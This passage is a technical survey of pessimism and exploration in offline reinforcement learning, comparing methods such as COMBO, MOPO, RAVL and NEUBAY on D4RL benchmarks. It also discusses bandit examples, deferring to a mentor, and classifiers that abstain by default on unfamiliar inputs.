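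new Q(s, a) = target − β · (ρ(s, a) − d(s, a)) / d_f(s, a)

where ρ is the pair's share of the simulated steps, d is its share of the recorded steps, and d_f is its share of the training mixture. β sets the strength of the penalty.

In the experiments, half of the mixture was recorded data and half was simulated. If the same simulated runs supply both ρ and the mixture, a pair that occurs only in simulation loses 2β at each update, one that occurs only in the recorded data gains 2β, and one that is equally common in both is unchanged. The simulator's accuracy on the pair does not affect these amounts. COMBO trains seven networks for its simulator and keeps the best five, but it picks among them at random for its simulated runs and never measures their disagreement.

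Unlike CQL, COMBO puts most of its penalty on simulated states that aren't in the log, so it can be less pessimistic about recorded states. Yu, Kumar and colleagues prove that COMBO is less pessimistic than CQL about recorded states on average, under a condition they expect to hold in practice. They also prove that COMBO doesn't overestimate the policy's average value at the start of a task if β is large enough. They choose the β that gives the smallest gap between the Q-values of simulated and recorded state-action pairs. This needs no trials outside the log, unlike the search over λ in MOPO.

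### Tasks the data did not demonstrate

Yu, Kumar and colleagues tested how far each method could depart from its data by changing the goal after the data had been collected. In halfcheetah-jump, the data comes from policies trained to run, but the new rewards are for jumping as high as possible while running. In ant-angle, a four-legged robot that had learned to run straight ahead has to run at an angle of 30 degrees. In the third task, a robotic arm has to close a door using data from policies trained to open one. The first two rows below give average returns and the last gives success rates.

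| Task | Best recorded run | COMBO | MOPO | MOReL | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-jump | 1808.6 | 5308.7 | 4016.6 | 3228.7 | 741.1 |
| ant-angle | 2311.9 | 2776.9 | 2530.9 | 2660.3 | 2473.4 |
| Door closing | 100% | 98.3% | 65.8% | 42.9% | 36.7% |

On the jumping task, CQL's policy did worse than the best run in its training log, a clear case of over-caution. All three simulator methods beat that run by a wide margin. The differences on ant-angle are small. About 5 percent of the recorded runs had closed the door, so the door task is not entirely new.

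Apart from how it builds in caution, COMBO largely follows MOPO's implementation, so its lead over MOPO comes mostly from that difference. Yu, Kumar and colleagues suggest that MOPO does worse because of its uncertainty estimates. On two tasks, halfcheetah-jump and ant-angle, they rescaled MOPO's estimates and the simulator's true error to run from 0 to 1, then fitted a straight line to predict the error from the estimates. The predictions were inaccurate on both tasks. Yu, Kumar and colleagues did not run the same check on MOReL's uncertainty measure.

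An earlier experiment with MOPO casts doubt on this explanation. On halfcheetah-jump, Yu, Thomas and colleagues also tried penalizing the simulator's true error, which they could compute because they had the real physics. The return was 3818.6, slightly lower than with MOPO's own estimate and far below COMBO's 5308.7. If inaccurate estimates were the main problem, using the true error should have closed much of the gap. Differences in tuning may explain some of the gap, since the scores come from separate papers, but the simulator's error may also be the wrong thing to penalize.

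COMBO had the highest score on 9 of 12 ordinary D4RL datasets, but MOReL did much better on two of those with random actions. It scored 53.6 on hopper-random and 37.3 on walker2d-random, compared with 17.9 and 7.0 for COMBO. Part of this lead may be due to MOReL's results coming from a newer version of the data. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) lists lower scores for MOReL, 38.1 and 16.0, which are still about twice COMBO's published scores. A method with an explicit uncertainty estimate can therefore outperform COMBO, at least when the data are varied but contain no good behavior to copy.

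### Choosing an uncertainty measure

An obvious weakness of MOPO's measure, u, is that it doesn't reflect disagreement between the networks. Suppose one network predicts that a robot's next speed will be 4 and another predicts 6, each with a standard deviation of 1. Then u is 1, and it would still be 1 if they predicted 0 and 10. The ensemble variance, a standard alternative, is the average of the networks' predicted variances plus the variance of their predicted means. It is 2 in the first case and 26 in the second.

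Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared six such measures with the simulator's true error. In one test, they trained simulators on one D4RL dataset and checked them on others from the same robot. In another, they trained policies in the simulator without a penalty, selected the policies whose returns the simulator overestimated most, and replayed their simulated steps in the real physics. The second test is harder and more relevant because it uses the errors that policies exploit.

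Two of the six measures were nearly useless on halfcheetah. The others ranked errors fairly well, and the ensemble standard deviation (the square root of the ensemble variance) did best. On hopper, its rank correlation with the true error was 0.79 in both tests, compared with 0.71 and 0.73 for MOPO's measure. On halfcheetah's exploited errors, the correlation fell to 0.61 for the ensemble standard deviation and 0.58 for MOPO's measure. Lu and colleagues conclude that measures still need to get better at detecting the errors that arise in practice.

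These measures respond more to simulator error than to distance from the data. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ensemble standard deviation scored 0.90 at detecting the largest 10 percent of errors and 0.79 at detecting the 10 percent of steps farthest from the data. This can reduce over-caution, because a simulator is sometimes accurate far from its data, and a penalty based only on distance would discourage those accurate steps too. The very largest errors remain hard to isolate. Averaged over possible thresholds, only about a quarter of the steps flagged by the best measures were among the worst 1 percent.

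The choice of penalty weight and run length mattered at least as much. On hopper-medium-expert, MOPO scored 24.9 in Lu and colleagues' own runs. An automated search raised this to 105.8 using the same uncertainty measure, but with a weight of about 39 and simulated runs of 43 steps. Over 12 datasets, the search raised the average from 34.2 to 65.2, close to the published averages of 64.4 for MOReL and 64.1 for COMBO. It usually chose the ensemble standard deviation or variance as the uncertainty measure. But the search relied on the policies' true scores, which aren't available from logged data. With a single setting for all datasets, the average was 49.0.

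Lu and colleagues' results fit with COMBO's regression. MOPO's measure has an ordinary correlation of 0.42 with the halfcheetah's exploited errors. Squaring that gives the share of the variation in error that a straight line explains, about 18 percent. For the ensemble standard deviation, the share is 27 percent. MOPO's measure is thus a poor guide to the size of an error, and even the better measures leave most of the variation unexplained.

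Together, the two studies support a narrower conclusion than COMBO's results alone suggest. COMBO beat particular uncertainty estimates with particular settings, and a well-tuned estimate can match it on ordinary D4RL tasks. The studies do not show whether a better estimate would also match COMBO at closing doors or jumping, because Lu and colleagues did not test those tasks.

Another limit of D4RL is that its physics has no randomness. MOPO's measure and the ensemble variance both include predicted noise, so in a noisy environment they may penalize actions whose odds the simulator predicts well. Lin and colleagues tested a trading task in which an agent has to sell a currency holding by a deadline while the exchange rate fluctuates at random. MOPO scored 64.7 and COMBO 55.0, both with large variation between runs, while CQL scored 89.4. Penalizing noise can't fully explain MOPO's lower score,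 since COMBO doesn't measure uncertainty and did no better.

### States at the edge of reach

Both COMBO and the uncertainty penalties are based on the idea that failures come from an inaccurate simulator, so a perfect simulator should make caution unnecessary. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned simulator with the real physics and changing nothing else. The methods that relied on uncertainty penalties mostly failed.

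This happens because the simulated runs are short. For example, a robot on a line can move at most one unit per step. Its log covers positions 0 to 10, and each simulated run starts at a logged position and lasts five steps. The robot can be no farther than position 14 after four steps, so it can reach position 14.5 only on the fifth, when the run ends and it can take no further action.

For each simulated step, the Bellman update changes only the Q-value of the state where the step began. Position 14.5 appears only as the end of a step. Its value therefore helps set the targets for other states, but no update corrects it. Sims and colleagues call such positions edge-of-reach states.

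Suppose the Q-network values position 14.5 at 1,000, which is far too high. The step leading there gets a target of about 990, and further updates raise the value of a starting position five steps back to about 950. The policy now heads for the edge because the values are highest there. Later runs end there more often, which puts the false value into more targets. The Q-network also generalizes, so raising the values of nearby states can raise the value at the edge again and repeat the cycle.

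Q-values on walker2d-medium-expert passed 10 billion when an ordinary learned simulator was used without the safeguards. Exaggerated rewards could not have caused this, because the simulated reward averaged 3.96 per step, the same as in the real physics, and Q-values that large would require rewards of around 100 million.

Sims and colleagues checked the mechanism in a simple two-dimensional world where they knew the correct values. Full episodes lasted 30 steps, but training runs lasted only 10. Even with perfect dynamics, the Q-values exploded and the policy headed for an arbitrary point at the edge, ignoring the actual rewards. Supplying the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4 percent of the states encountered in training, solved the problem.

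With a perfect simulator, there is no disagreement between model predictions, so the penalties in MOPO, MOReL and similar methods become zero and the methods all become the same procedure with no safeguard. The table compares MOBILE, a leading penalty method from 2023, with RAVL, the alternative that Sims and colleagues propose. In the table, "learned" and "perfect" refer to the simulator.

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned | MOBILE, perfect | RAVL, learned | RAVL, perfect |
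|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| hopper-medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| walker2d-medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

The collapse is not universal, since results on halfcheetah-medium barely changed. A perfect simulator would remove the need for short runs, but a learned simulator can become more accurate without becoming good enough for full-length runs. When Sims and colleagues blended learned predictions with true ones on walker2d-medium-expert, MOPO failed as the blend became more accurate, even though they tried values of λ from 1 to 200. Longer runs should leave fewer states at the edge, which may partly explain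 why Lu and colleagues' search often selected them. NEUBAY, a 2026 method without built-in pessimism, also relies on long runs.

### Pessimism about values

RAVL (Reach-Aware Value Learning) measures uncertainty about Q-values rather than about the simulator. It trains several Q-networks, usually ten, on the simulated and recorded steps, and takes the shared minimum and the diversity term from EDAC. At the edge of reach, no update has corrected the networks' values, so their estimates spread out and the minimum falls. In the two-dimensional world, the networks' estimates differed much more at edge-of-reach states than elsewhere.

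Even so, RAVL is cautious in different places from EDAC. EDAC's Q-networks are trained only on recorded actions, so they disagree when the policy chooses something else. In RAVL's simulated runs, the policy chooses the actions, so the networks are trained on those actions even if they were never recorded. The unfamiliar cases are then mainly the states where runs end. This leaves the policy freer to depart from the log, and RAVL scored 78.7 on halfcheetah-medium, compared with 65.9 for EDAC. On hopper-medium it did worse, scoring 90.6 against EDAC's 101.6.

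The perfect-simulator test separates uncertainty about the simulator from uncertainty about the Q-values, which are easy to confuse. The simulator had no error, so an uncertainty estimate of zero was correct, but the Q-values at the edge were still wrong. A more accurate estimate could not have helped, because the estimate contained no information about those Q-values.

Penalties on simulator error still work with today's learned simulators. Sims and colleagues suggest this is because simulators tend to be least accurate far from the logged data, where runs are also most likely to end at an edge-of-reach state. On three datasets, the correlation between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's Q-networks was 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27. An estimate of the wrong quantity can therefore protect a policy as long as it happens to be high at edge-of-reach states, but MOPO's protection weakens as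 the simulator improves.

COMBO may be less vulnerable to this problem, although Sims and colleagues include it among the methods that do not address it. Their test with a perfect simulator covered only uncertainty penalties. COMBO's penalty would not become zero in that test, because it depends on how often simulated runs visit a state-action pair. But the penalty may also miss states at the edge, since the runs take no actions there.

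RAVL has the opposite weakness. If a simulator wrongly lets a robot walk through a wall, all ten Q-networks will train on those steps and may give the route similarly high values. Sims and colleagues note that D4RL's learned simulators are accurate enough for this to matter little, but that the two problems may occur together elsewhere. On tasks where the agent sees only images, they kept a penalty for simulator uncertainty alongside the Q-network ensemble because using both improved performance.

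## A two-armed bandit and the cost of avoiding the unknown

Pessimism of either kind can make a system pass up a good action only because nobody has tried it. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) isolate this problem in a two-armed bandit in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. One arm gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is 0.5. Every record in the dataset comes from this arm. After training, the agent gets 100 pulls and sees the reward from each.

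The reward models in an ensemble trained on these data all predict a reward of about 0.5 for the known arm. Their predictions for the unseen arm vary widely, making the ensemble's uncertainty about ten times larger there. The uncertainty estimate is therefore accurate in this example, and the outcome depends on how the agent uses it.

Suppose the uncertainty is 0.03 on the known arm and 0.3 on the unseen one, and the agent subtracts twice the uncertainty from each arm's estimated reward. The known arm scores 0.5 − 0.06 = 0.44. The unseen arm scores at most 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, even if a model predicts that it pays on every pull. The agent never pulls the unseen arm, so it never gets the data that would reduce the uncertainty. It stays on the known arm for all 100 pulls and earns 50 on average, whatever the other arm pays.

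Another agent pulls the unseen arm ten times and then commits to whichever arm looks better. If the unseen arm gives an average reward of 0.9, this agent earns about 10 × 0.9 + 90 × 0.9 = 90. If the average is 0.1, it earns about 10 × 0.1 + 90 × 0.5 = 46. In either case, the agent commits to the wrong arm less than 0.2 percent of the time. Exploring gains 40 or loses 4 compared with always pulling the known arm, which earns about 50.

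### When exploring pays

If 0.9 and 0.1 are the only possible payoffs, exploring is better on average when the chance of 0.9 is above 4/44, or 1 in 11. The threshold is lower when more pulls remain. With 1,000 pulls, exploring gains 400 or loses 4, so a 1 in 100 chance is enough. With only ten pulls, the agent spends all of them on the unseen arm and earns 9 or 1 instead of 5, so exploring is better on average only if the arm is more likely to be good than bad.

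Now suppose that every payoff between 0 and 1 is equally likely. An agent that had to choose one arm for all 100 pulls would expect to earn 50 from either. An agent that first tries the unseen arm ten times earns about 60 on average, only because it can switch after seeing the results.

These calculations assume that a bad pull loses only one reward. Suppose instead that a failure on the unseen arm breaks the machine and ends the run. If that arm gives a reward on 90 percent of pulls, an agent that commits to it collects about 9 rewards on average before the first failure. Staying on the known arm yields 50, although it gives less per pull. Even ten trial pulls of the unseen arm would break the machine 65 percent of the time. Being able to switch arms doesn't help, because the agent learns of the danger only when the run is over.

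### Averaging over possible worlds

*Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) develops the case for exploring into a general approach. A limited dataset is compatible with many different environments, or "worlds", that agree on the recorded actions but differ on others. A Bayesian agent uses the data to give each world a probability, then looks for the policy with the highest average reward under those probabilities. A pessimistic agent looks for the policy that does best in the worst plausible world.

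The agent doesn't know which world it is in, but what happens as it acts is evidence. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

P(world | data, history) ∝ P(world | data) · P(history | world)

The best action can therefore depend on the current state and everything the agent has seen during the run. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best policy is in general adaptive in this sense, and that on some problems even the best fixed policy does far worse.

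Suppose the unseen arm is equally likely to have a success rate of 0.9 or 0.1. One failure reduces the probability that it is the good arm from 50 to 10 percent, and three in a row reduce it to about 0.1 percent. Another pull is then no longer worthwhile. An agent that now returns to the known arm has given up three pulls of that arm, worth 1.5 on average, whereas a fixed plan of ten trials would have continued.

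Ghosh and colleagues also give the example of a driver whose records come mostly from main roads, with a few trips along shorter side streets. A driver following a pessimistic policy keeps to the main roads, while one following an adaptive policy starts down a side street and turns back if the traffic is bad, which works only because turning back is possible.

Their algorithm, APE-V, approximates this behavior by training an ensemble of Q-networks, each representing one possible world. The policy takes as input the weight currently assigned to each network. As the agent acts, networks whose predictions do not fit the observed steps lose weight.

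One test puts the agent in a room with four doors, only one of them unlocked, and shows it a picture whose category indicates which one. A fixed policy that misclassifies the picture keeps trying the same locked door until time runs out. APE-V often got out even when only one network in the ensemble had classified the picture correctly. A policy trained on the ensemble's lower confidence bound did much worse in such cases, because the networks that were wrong made the correct door look too risky.

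The gains were smaller elsewhere. After training on 1,000 mazes, APE-V solved 79 percent of new ones, against 75 percent for a pessimistic version. After training on 200, the figures were 31 and 23 percent. On D4RL, APE-V improved only slightly on SAC-N. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to datasets that rarely leave several distinct strategies open. APE-V also trained its Q-networks with SAC-N's pessimistic minimum on the D4RL tasks, so those results do not isolate the effect of the Bayesian approach.

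### NEUBAY

Ni, Derman and colleagues remove the pessimism altogether in NEUBAY, short for "neutral Bayesian". NEUBAY trains 100 simulator networks on the log and uses a single network throughout each simulated run. The policy remembers the run so far, so it can learn to infer which simulator it is in.

Without a penalty, overestimation returns, and NEUBAY limits it by using long simulated runs. Over a run of H steps, the training target for the first step is in effect the sum of the simulated rewards plus γ^H times the Q-value at the end. If γ is 0.99, an error of 100 in that Q-value adds about 95 to the target after five steps but only about 5 after 300. Short runs, which cause the edge-of-reach problem, therefore pass on almost the whole error.

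To limit the build-up of simulator errors, NEUBAY stops a run when the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. Unlike MOReL's halt state, stopping carries no low reward, and the Q-network estimates the reward that would have followed. NEUBAY therefore uses its explicit uncertainty estimate to decide how far to trust the simulator, not to discourage unfamiliar actions. On most tasks, the 75th percentile of run length was between 64 and 512 steps. When Ni, Derman and colleagues lowered the disagreement limit so that 10 percent of the recorded steps exceeded it, the average score on D4RL's running and hopping tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

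They tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets, including NeoRL, a benchmark with narrower data than D4RL. The table compares NEUBAY's averages with those of the best conservative method (one that uses either kind of pessimism). For the robotic hand and the mazes, the comparison covers only methods that learn a simulator.

| Tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL running and hopping | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 (VIPO) |
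| NeoRL running and hopping | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 (VIPO) |
| D4RL robotic hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 (MoMo) |
| D4RL AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 (LEQ) |

NEUBAY achieved the highest average scores to date on seven datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin. On the 12 D4RL running and hopping datasets, it also beat the older conservative methods, including EDAC (76.0), COMBO (66.8) and CQL (61.6). But the best conservative method had a higher average score than NEUBAY in all four groups.

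NEUBAY's results depend heavily on the data. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets with low-quality behavior, and on 5 of 7 with mediocre behavior but moderately broad coverage. With mediocre behavior and narrow coverage, it was among the best on only 3 of 15. The low-quality datasets resemble the bandit because their logs contain few good actions to stay close to. With narrow data, the simulators have little to learn from, so they remain poor even when 100 of them are averaged.

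Adding an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY tests the lesson of the bandit example more directly. A light penalty left the average score on D4RL's running and hopping tasks almost unchanged, at 80.4, and the heaviest reduced it to 57.4. Heavy penalties significantly lowered scores on 6 of 8 low-quality datasets, which is consistent with the bandit example. On hopper-medium, however, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Each dataset that benefited needed a different penalty weight, and Ni, Derman and colleagues had already used the policies' true scores to tune two other settings for each dataset.

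The evidence that NEUBAY's success comes from adapting while acting is mixed. Without memory, NEUBAY scored 75.8 instead of 80.1 on the D4RL running and hopping tasks, but it did slightly better than the full version on NeoRL. Memory was essential only on AntMaze, where removing it cut the average score from 43.2 to 1.3 on the four mazes that NEUBAY could solve. Much of NEUBAY's success on the running tasks must therefore come from long simulated runs and a large ensemble. Ni, Derman and colleagues recommend restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

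### When live trials follow

The outcome of the bandit example depended largely on how many pulls remained. Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025) study this effect in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*. Their bandits can have any number of arms, and the agent starts with a log and then makes live pulls. They compare the lower confidence bound with its opposite, the upper confidence bound, which adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the average and so favors arms with few trials.

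When only one pull is left, the optimistic rule may use it on an untested arm, even though no later pull can benefit from the result. Over a long run of T pulls, the pessimistic rule's worst-case loss grows in proportion to T, because it may never leave an inferior arm, while the optimistic rule's worst-case loss grows roughly with √T. Pessimism is preferable when the run is short and the log covers the arms unevenly. If the log covers them evenly, optimism does at least as well for a run of any length, apart from constant and logarithmic factors.

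The OTO algorithm explores within a budget. It sets a benchmark slightly below the reward the safest arm is almost certain to give, and every safe pull adds the difference to the budget. An exploratory pull counts as if it earned the lowest plausible reward for its arm. The budget also includes what the agent could still add by making safe pulls before the end.

Suppose the safest arm's lower bound is 0.48 and the benchmark is 0.46. A safe pull adds 0.02 to the budget, and a pull of an untested arm that might yield nothing subtracts 0.46. With 100 pulls in total, OTO can make four exploratory pulls before it has seen any good results. With 1,000 pulls it can make 41, and with ten it can't make any. Good results raise the arm's lowest plausible reward, which allows more exploration. Sentenac and colleagues prove that OTO does nearly as well as the better of the two rules at every point in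 the run. But the budget only limits the loss of average reward, so the analysis doesn't cover a single pull that destroys the machine.

A live task may also differ from the one in the log. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares policies trained for high predicted reward with policies trained for low simulator uncertainty. The most pessimistic policy did best when the live task matched the log, and the most optimistic did best when the physics and rewards had changed. The paper's method, HiP3, therefore keeps a pool of policies that balance reward and uncertainty differently, and learns during the live phase which one to use in each state. HiP3 had the best average performance in both settings.

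In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that whenever a policy will keep learning, offline training should leave it some chance of trying uncertain actions. If training reduces an action's probability almost to zero, the policy may rarely try it later and so may never learn that it was good. They accept that some pessimism may still be necessary, partly because overestimation returns without it, and that pessimism fits naturally with safety requirements when the stakes are high.

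### Pessimism with the wrong reward

The case for exploring depends on the agent's reward being correct. If the bandit's reward signal were reversed, an exploring agent would find the worse arm and commit to it, while a pessimistic agent would still stay on the known arm.

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found that this protection can be surprisingly strong. They replaced the rewards in the hopper datasets with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards multiplied by −1, then trained policies with ATAC, a pessimistic algorithm. The resulting policies often did much better than the policy that had collected the data, and in some cases better than policies trained on the true rewards. The policies also kept the hopper upright for longer, although none of the false rewards encouraged this. Similar effects appeared with other algorithms,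 including CQL, on dozens of datasets.

A small grid world, where the goal is to reach a key and avoid lava, shows how this happens. Recorded runs that touched the lava stopped early, while the others continued, and a run that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. Li and colleagues trained pessimistic value iteration on these data with each of the false rewards. The algorithm gives the lowest values to anything outside the data, including whatever would have followed a run that stopped early. The policy therefore learns to stay where the records continue, which leads it to the key. Copying the recorded actions failed because an action that is common in the data can still lead to a place where the data end.

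Li and colleagues prove that a policy trained on a false reward can be close to the best one under these conditions:

- The data cover the states and actions that the best policy would visit.
- The algorithm is pessimistic enough.
- Among policies that stay within the data over the long run, those that score well on the false reward also do well on the true one.

The third condition is hard to meet. It holds for data from an optimal policy, since the only way to stay within such data is to act optimally. It can also hold for poor data if the bad runs end early, as in the grid world. Safety instead requires that the data contain only safe states. A sufficiently pessimistic policy then has only a small chance of leaving those states, whatever reward it learned from.

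This protection has the same cause as the loss in the two-armed bandit, where an algorithm that stays within the data never tries an arm that might yield a reward of 0.9. Li and colleagues warn that a dataset's bias can also run against what the user wants, and then even the correct reward may not produce the right behavior. Broader data allow a better policy when the reward is right, but also let a wrong reward do more harm. D4RL comparisons are harder to interpret as a result, because a high score may partly reflect how the data were collected rather than how good the algorithm is. Li and colleagues suggest also training each algorithm on false rewards to separate the two effects.

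### Deferring to a mentor

An agent can also ask someone else to act, which avoids the choice between ignoring an unfamiliar option and trying it blindly. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, analyze an idealized agent of this kind. Like the Bayesian agents above, it gives a probability to each possible world and updates these probabilities as it acts. But when it plans, it considers only the most probable worlds that together make up a fixed share β of its belief, such as 95 percent, and picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across them.

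At each step, the agent may let a mentor, such as a human, choose the action. To decide whether to defer, it draws one possible world and one possible model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates how much reward that mentor would collect in that world. It defers if that reward exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case reward is zero.

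Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world is among those the agent considers possible, that the mentor's true policy is among the agent's models of the mentor, and that actual rewards never fall below some positive minimum. From this, they prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring falls toward zero. The agent can do better than the mentor, for example by always choosing the better of two actions when the mentor picks between them with a coin flip.

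Their main safety result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. The designers do not need to describe the event in advance. For any such event, the agent considers a world that matches the real one until the event occurs and gives zero reward forever after. No observation can rule this world out before the event happens. If β is high enough, this world stays in the set that the agent plans for, so the worst-case value of causing the event is zero. The agent then chooses something else or defers.

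β may need to be very close to 1. If the agent initially gives this world a probability of 0.001, the bound on the chance of failure is (1 − β)/0.001. A β of 0.99999 limits the chance to 1 percent, but a β of 0.95 gives a bound above 1, which guarantees nothing. The result also requires the agent's set of possible worlds to include a world of this kind for the event in question.

In the bandit, such an agent would leave the first pull of the unseen arm to the mentor. The agent can learn the arm's reward if the mentor pulls it occasionally. But if the mentor never would, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never will either, even if the reward is 0.9, because the theorem applies to good new events as well as bad ones. The theorem also doesn't rule out the mentor causing a disaster.

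The agent is also impractical, because its calculations are intractable except for very simple sets of worlds. Its performance guarantees hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long it takes to match the mentor or how often it defers before then. Cohen and Hutter note that bounds on the total loss are impossible in environments this general, because some contain traps from which the agent can never recover.

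## Image classifiers whose default output is to abstain

Cohen and Hutter's agent defers to a mentor only after calculations that are usually intractable. Neural networks often produce one fixed output when an image is unlike their training data. If that output is to abstain, an ordinary image classifier may be similarly cautious without extra computation or an estimate of its uncertainty.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, call this default output the optimal constant solution. It is the output that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to give the same output for every input, so it depends on the loss used. A standard classifier is trained with cross-entropy loss, which penalizes giving the right class a low probability, so its default is to give each class a probability equal to its share of the training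 data. With ten equally common classes, that is 10 percent each. If a network is trained to predict a number with squared-error loss, its default is the average of the training values.

### Evidence for the drift

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on data that differed from the training data. For example, they tested networks trained on ordinary photos on sketches and artistic renditions of the same objects, and networks trained on product reviews by one group of people on reviews by another group. The image models were convolutional networks, and the text model was DistilBERT, a small transformer. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. A score of 0.5 meant the classifier could not distinguish the two, and a score of 1 meant it distinguished them perfectly. As this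 score rose, the networks' outputs moved closer to their defaults.

The pattern held for cross-entropy, squared error and a Gaussian loss, which trains a network to predict both a value and a margin of error. With the Gaussian loss, the default margin is wide because it has to cover the whole range of training values. The predicted margins grew as inputs became less familiar, which rules out the simpler explanation that all outputs shrink toward zero on unfamiliar inputs.

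The review data are weaker evidence than the rest because Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that had been misclassified, in order to make the shift larger. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could bring the outputs closer to the default.

### Why the default takes over

Each layer of a network multiplies the previous layer's signal by a set of weights and adds constants called biases. After training, the weights respond strongly to only a few directions in the signal, and signals from familiar images mostly point in those directions. Signals from unfamiliar images match them less well, so the multiplication gives a smaller result. This reduction accumulates over the later layers until the biases, which are the same for every input, determine most of the output.

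Kang and colleagues checked both parts of this explanation on rotated handwritten digits and small photos with added noise. More rotation or noise weakened the signal in the later layers. They also calculated what a network would output if the signal at a late layer were zero, leaving only the constants, and the result was close to the default. They found the same trends in a larger network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes.

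Their theorem covers the much simpler case of deep, wide networks without constant terms that learn to separate two classes, with inputs of limited size. The networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Each layer of such a network has a single direction that matters. If the signals from a group of inputs have almost no component in that direction at even one layer, the final output for that group is small on average. Kang and colleagues hypothesize that unfamiliar inputs produce such signals, but the theorem does not prove it. In a separate result, they add one constant at the end of the network and show that the training examples closest to the boundary between the classes determine its value. The constant matches the default if those examples have the same mix of classes as the full dataset.

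The drift also has known exceptions. When Kang and colleagues altered images of digits specifically to fool a classifier, the signals grew stronger and the outputs moved away from the default. The same happened when they added specks of noise to photos of faces, although blurring the photos had the expected effect. The network's estimates of age from these photos rose with the noise, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

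The altered digits show that the default can be exploited. Even if networks usually drift toward a default, anything that searches for inputs with high outputs will tend to find the exceptions. This may be why a maximizing policy still finds overestimated actions. Kang and colleagues leave Q-learning to future work.

### Making abstention the default

To turn the drift into caution, Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict rewards instead of classes. The network estimates the reward for naming each class and for abstaining, and the system takes the option with the highest estimate. The reward is +1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so under Chow's rule the threshold for answering is an 80 percent probability of being right.

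With ten equally common classes, naming any given class is right a tenth of the time, so its average reward is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5. Abstaining always earns 0. The default estimates equal these averages, so the classifier abstains by default.

Suppose the constants in the last layer equal these defaults, and a clear photo of a car produces a signal that adds 4.5 to the estimate for "car". The estimate is then −3.5 + 4.5 = 1, and the system answers. If an unusual photo of a car produces only half that signal, the estimate is −3.5 + 2.25 = −1.25, and the system abstains. It abstains whenever the signal is below about 78 percent of its strength for the clear photo.

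A standard classifier gives each class a score, then uses the softmax function to convert the scores into positive probabilities that add up to 1. If "car" scores 7 and the other nine classes score 0, the probability of "car" is about 99 percent. Halving the scores reduces it to 79 percent, but "car" still has the highest probability, so the classifier still outputs "car". By default, the classifier divides all the probability among the classes and has no option to abstain.

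Predicting rewards does not always make a classifier cautious by default. Suppose 95 percent of the patients in a set of medical scans are healthy, and a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4 and abstaining earns 0. Always answering "healthy" then earns an average of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.75, so a reward predictor trained on these scans would tend to answer "healthy" on an unfamiliar scan. With these payoffs, it would abstain by default only if no class made up more than 80 percent of the training data.

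### The comparison on four datasets

Kang and colleagues compared the reward predictor with a standard classifier on four image datasets, using the same payoffs. They also included an "oracle", a classifier calibrated on the shifted test data that abstained when its confidence fell below the best threshold for the payoffs. No deployed system could be calibrated this way, because it requires labeled examples of the unfamiliar data in advance.

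The three methods earned similar rewards on familiar images. As the images became less familiar, the reward predictor and the oracle abstained more often, while the standard classifier kept answering. The reward predictor's lead over the standard classifier grew, and this lead was large compared with how far the reward predictor trailed the oracle.

The standard classifier is easy to beat here because it had no confidence threshold. If it classifies a fraction a of the images correctly, it scores 5a − 4 on average, which is −1.5 at 50 percent accuracy. A system that abstained on every image would score 0 and beat it whenever its accuracy was below 80 percent. The experiment shows that the choice of training loss can make a network cautious, but it does not compare built-in caution with an explicit uncertainty estimate that an engineer could use. That comparison would need a classifier calibrated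 on familiar data that abstains when its confidence is below 0.8. In the car example, such a classifier would also abstain when the signal was halved, because its confidence would be 79 percent. Kang and colleagues say that their method is probably no better than the best existing ones.

### High confidence far from the data

An earlier result seems to contradict the drift. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that multiplying nearly any input by a large enough number makes a ReLU classifier almost certain of some class.

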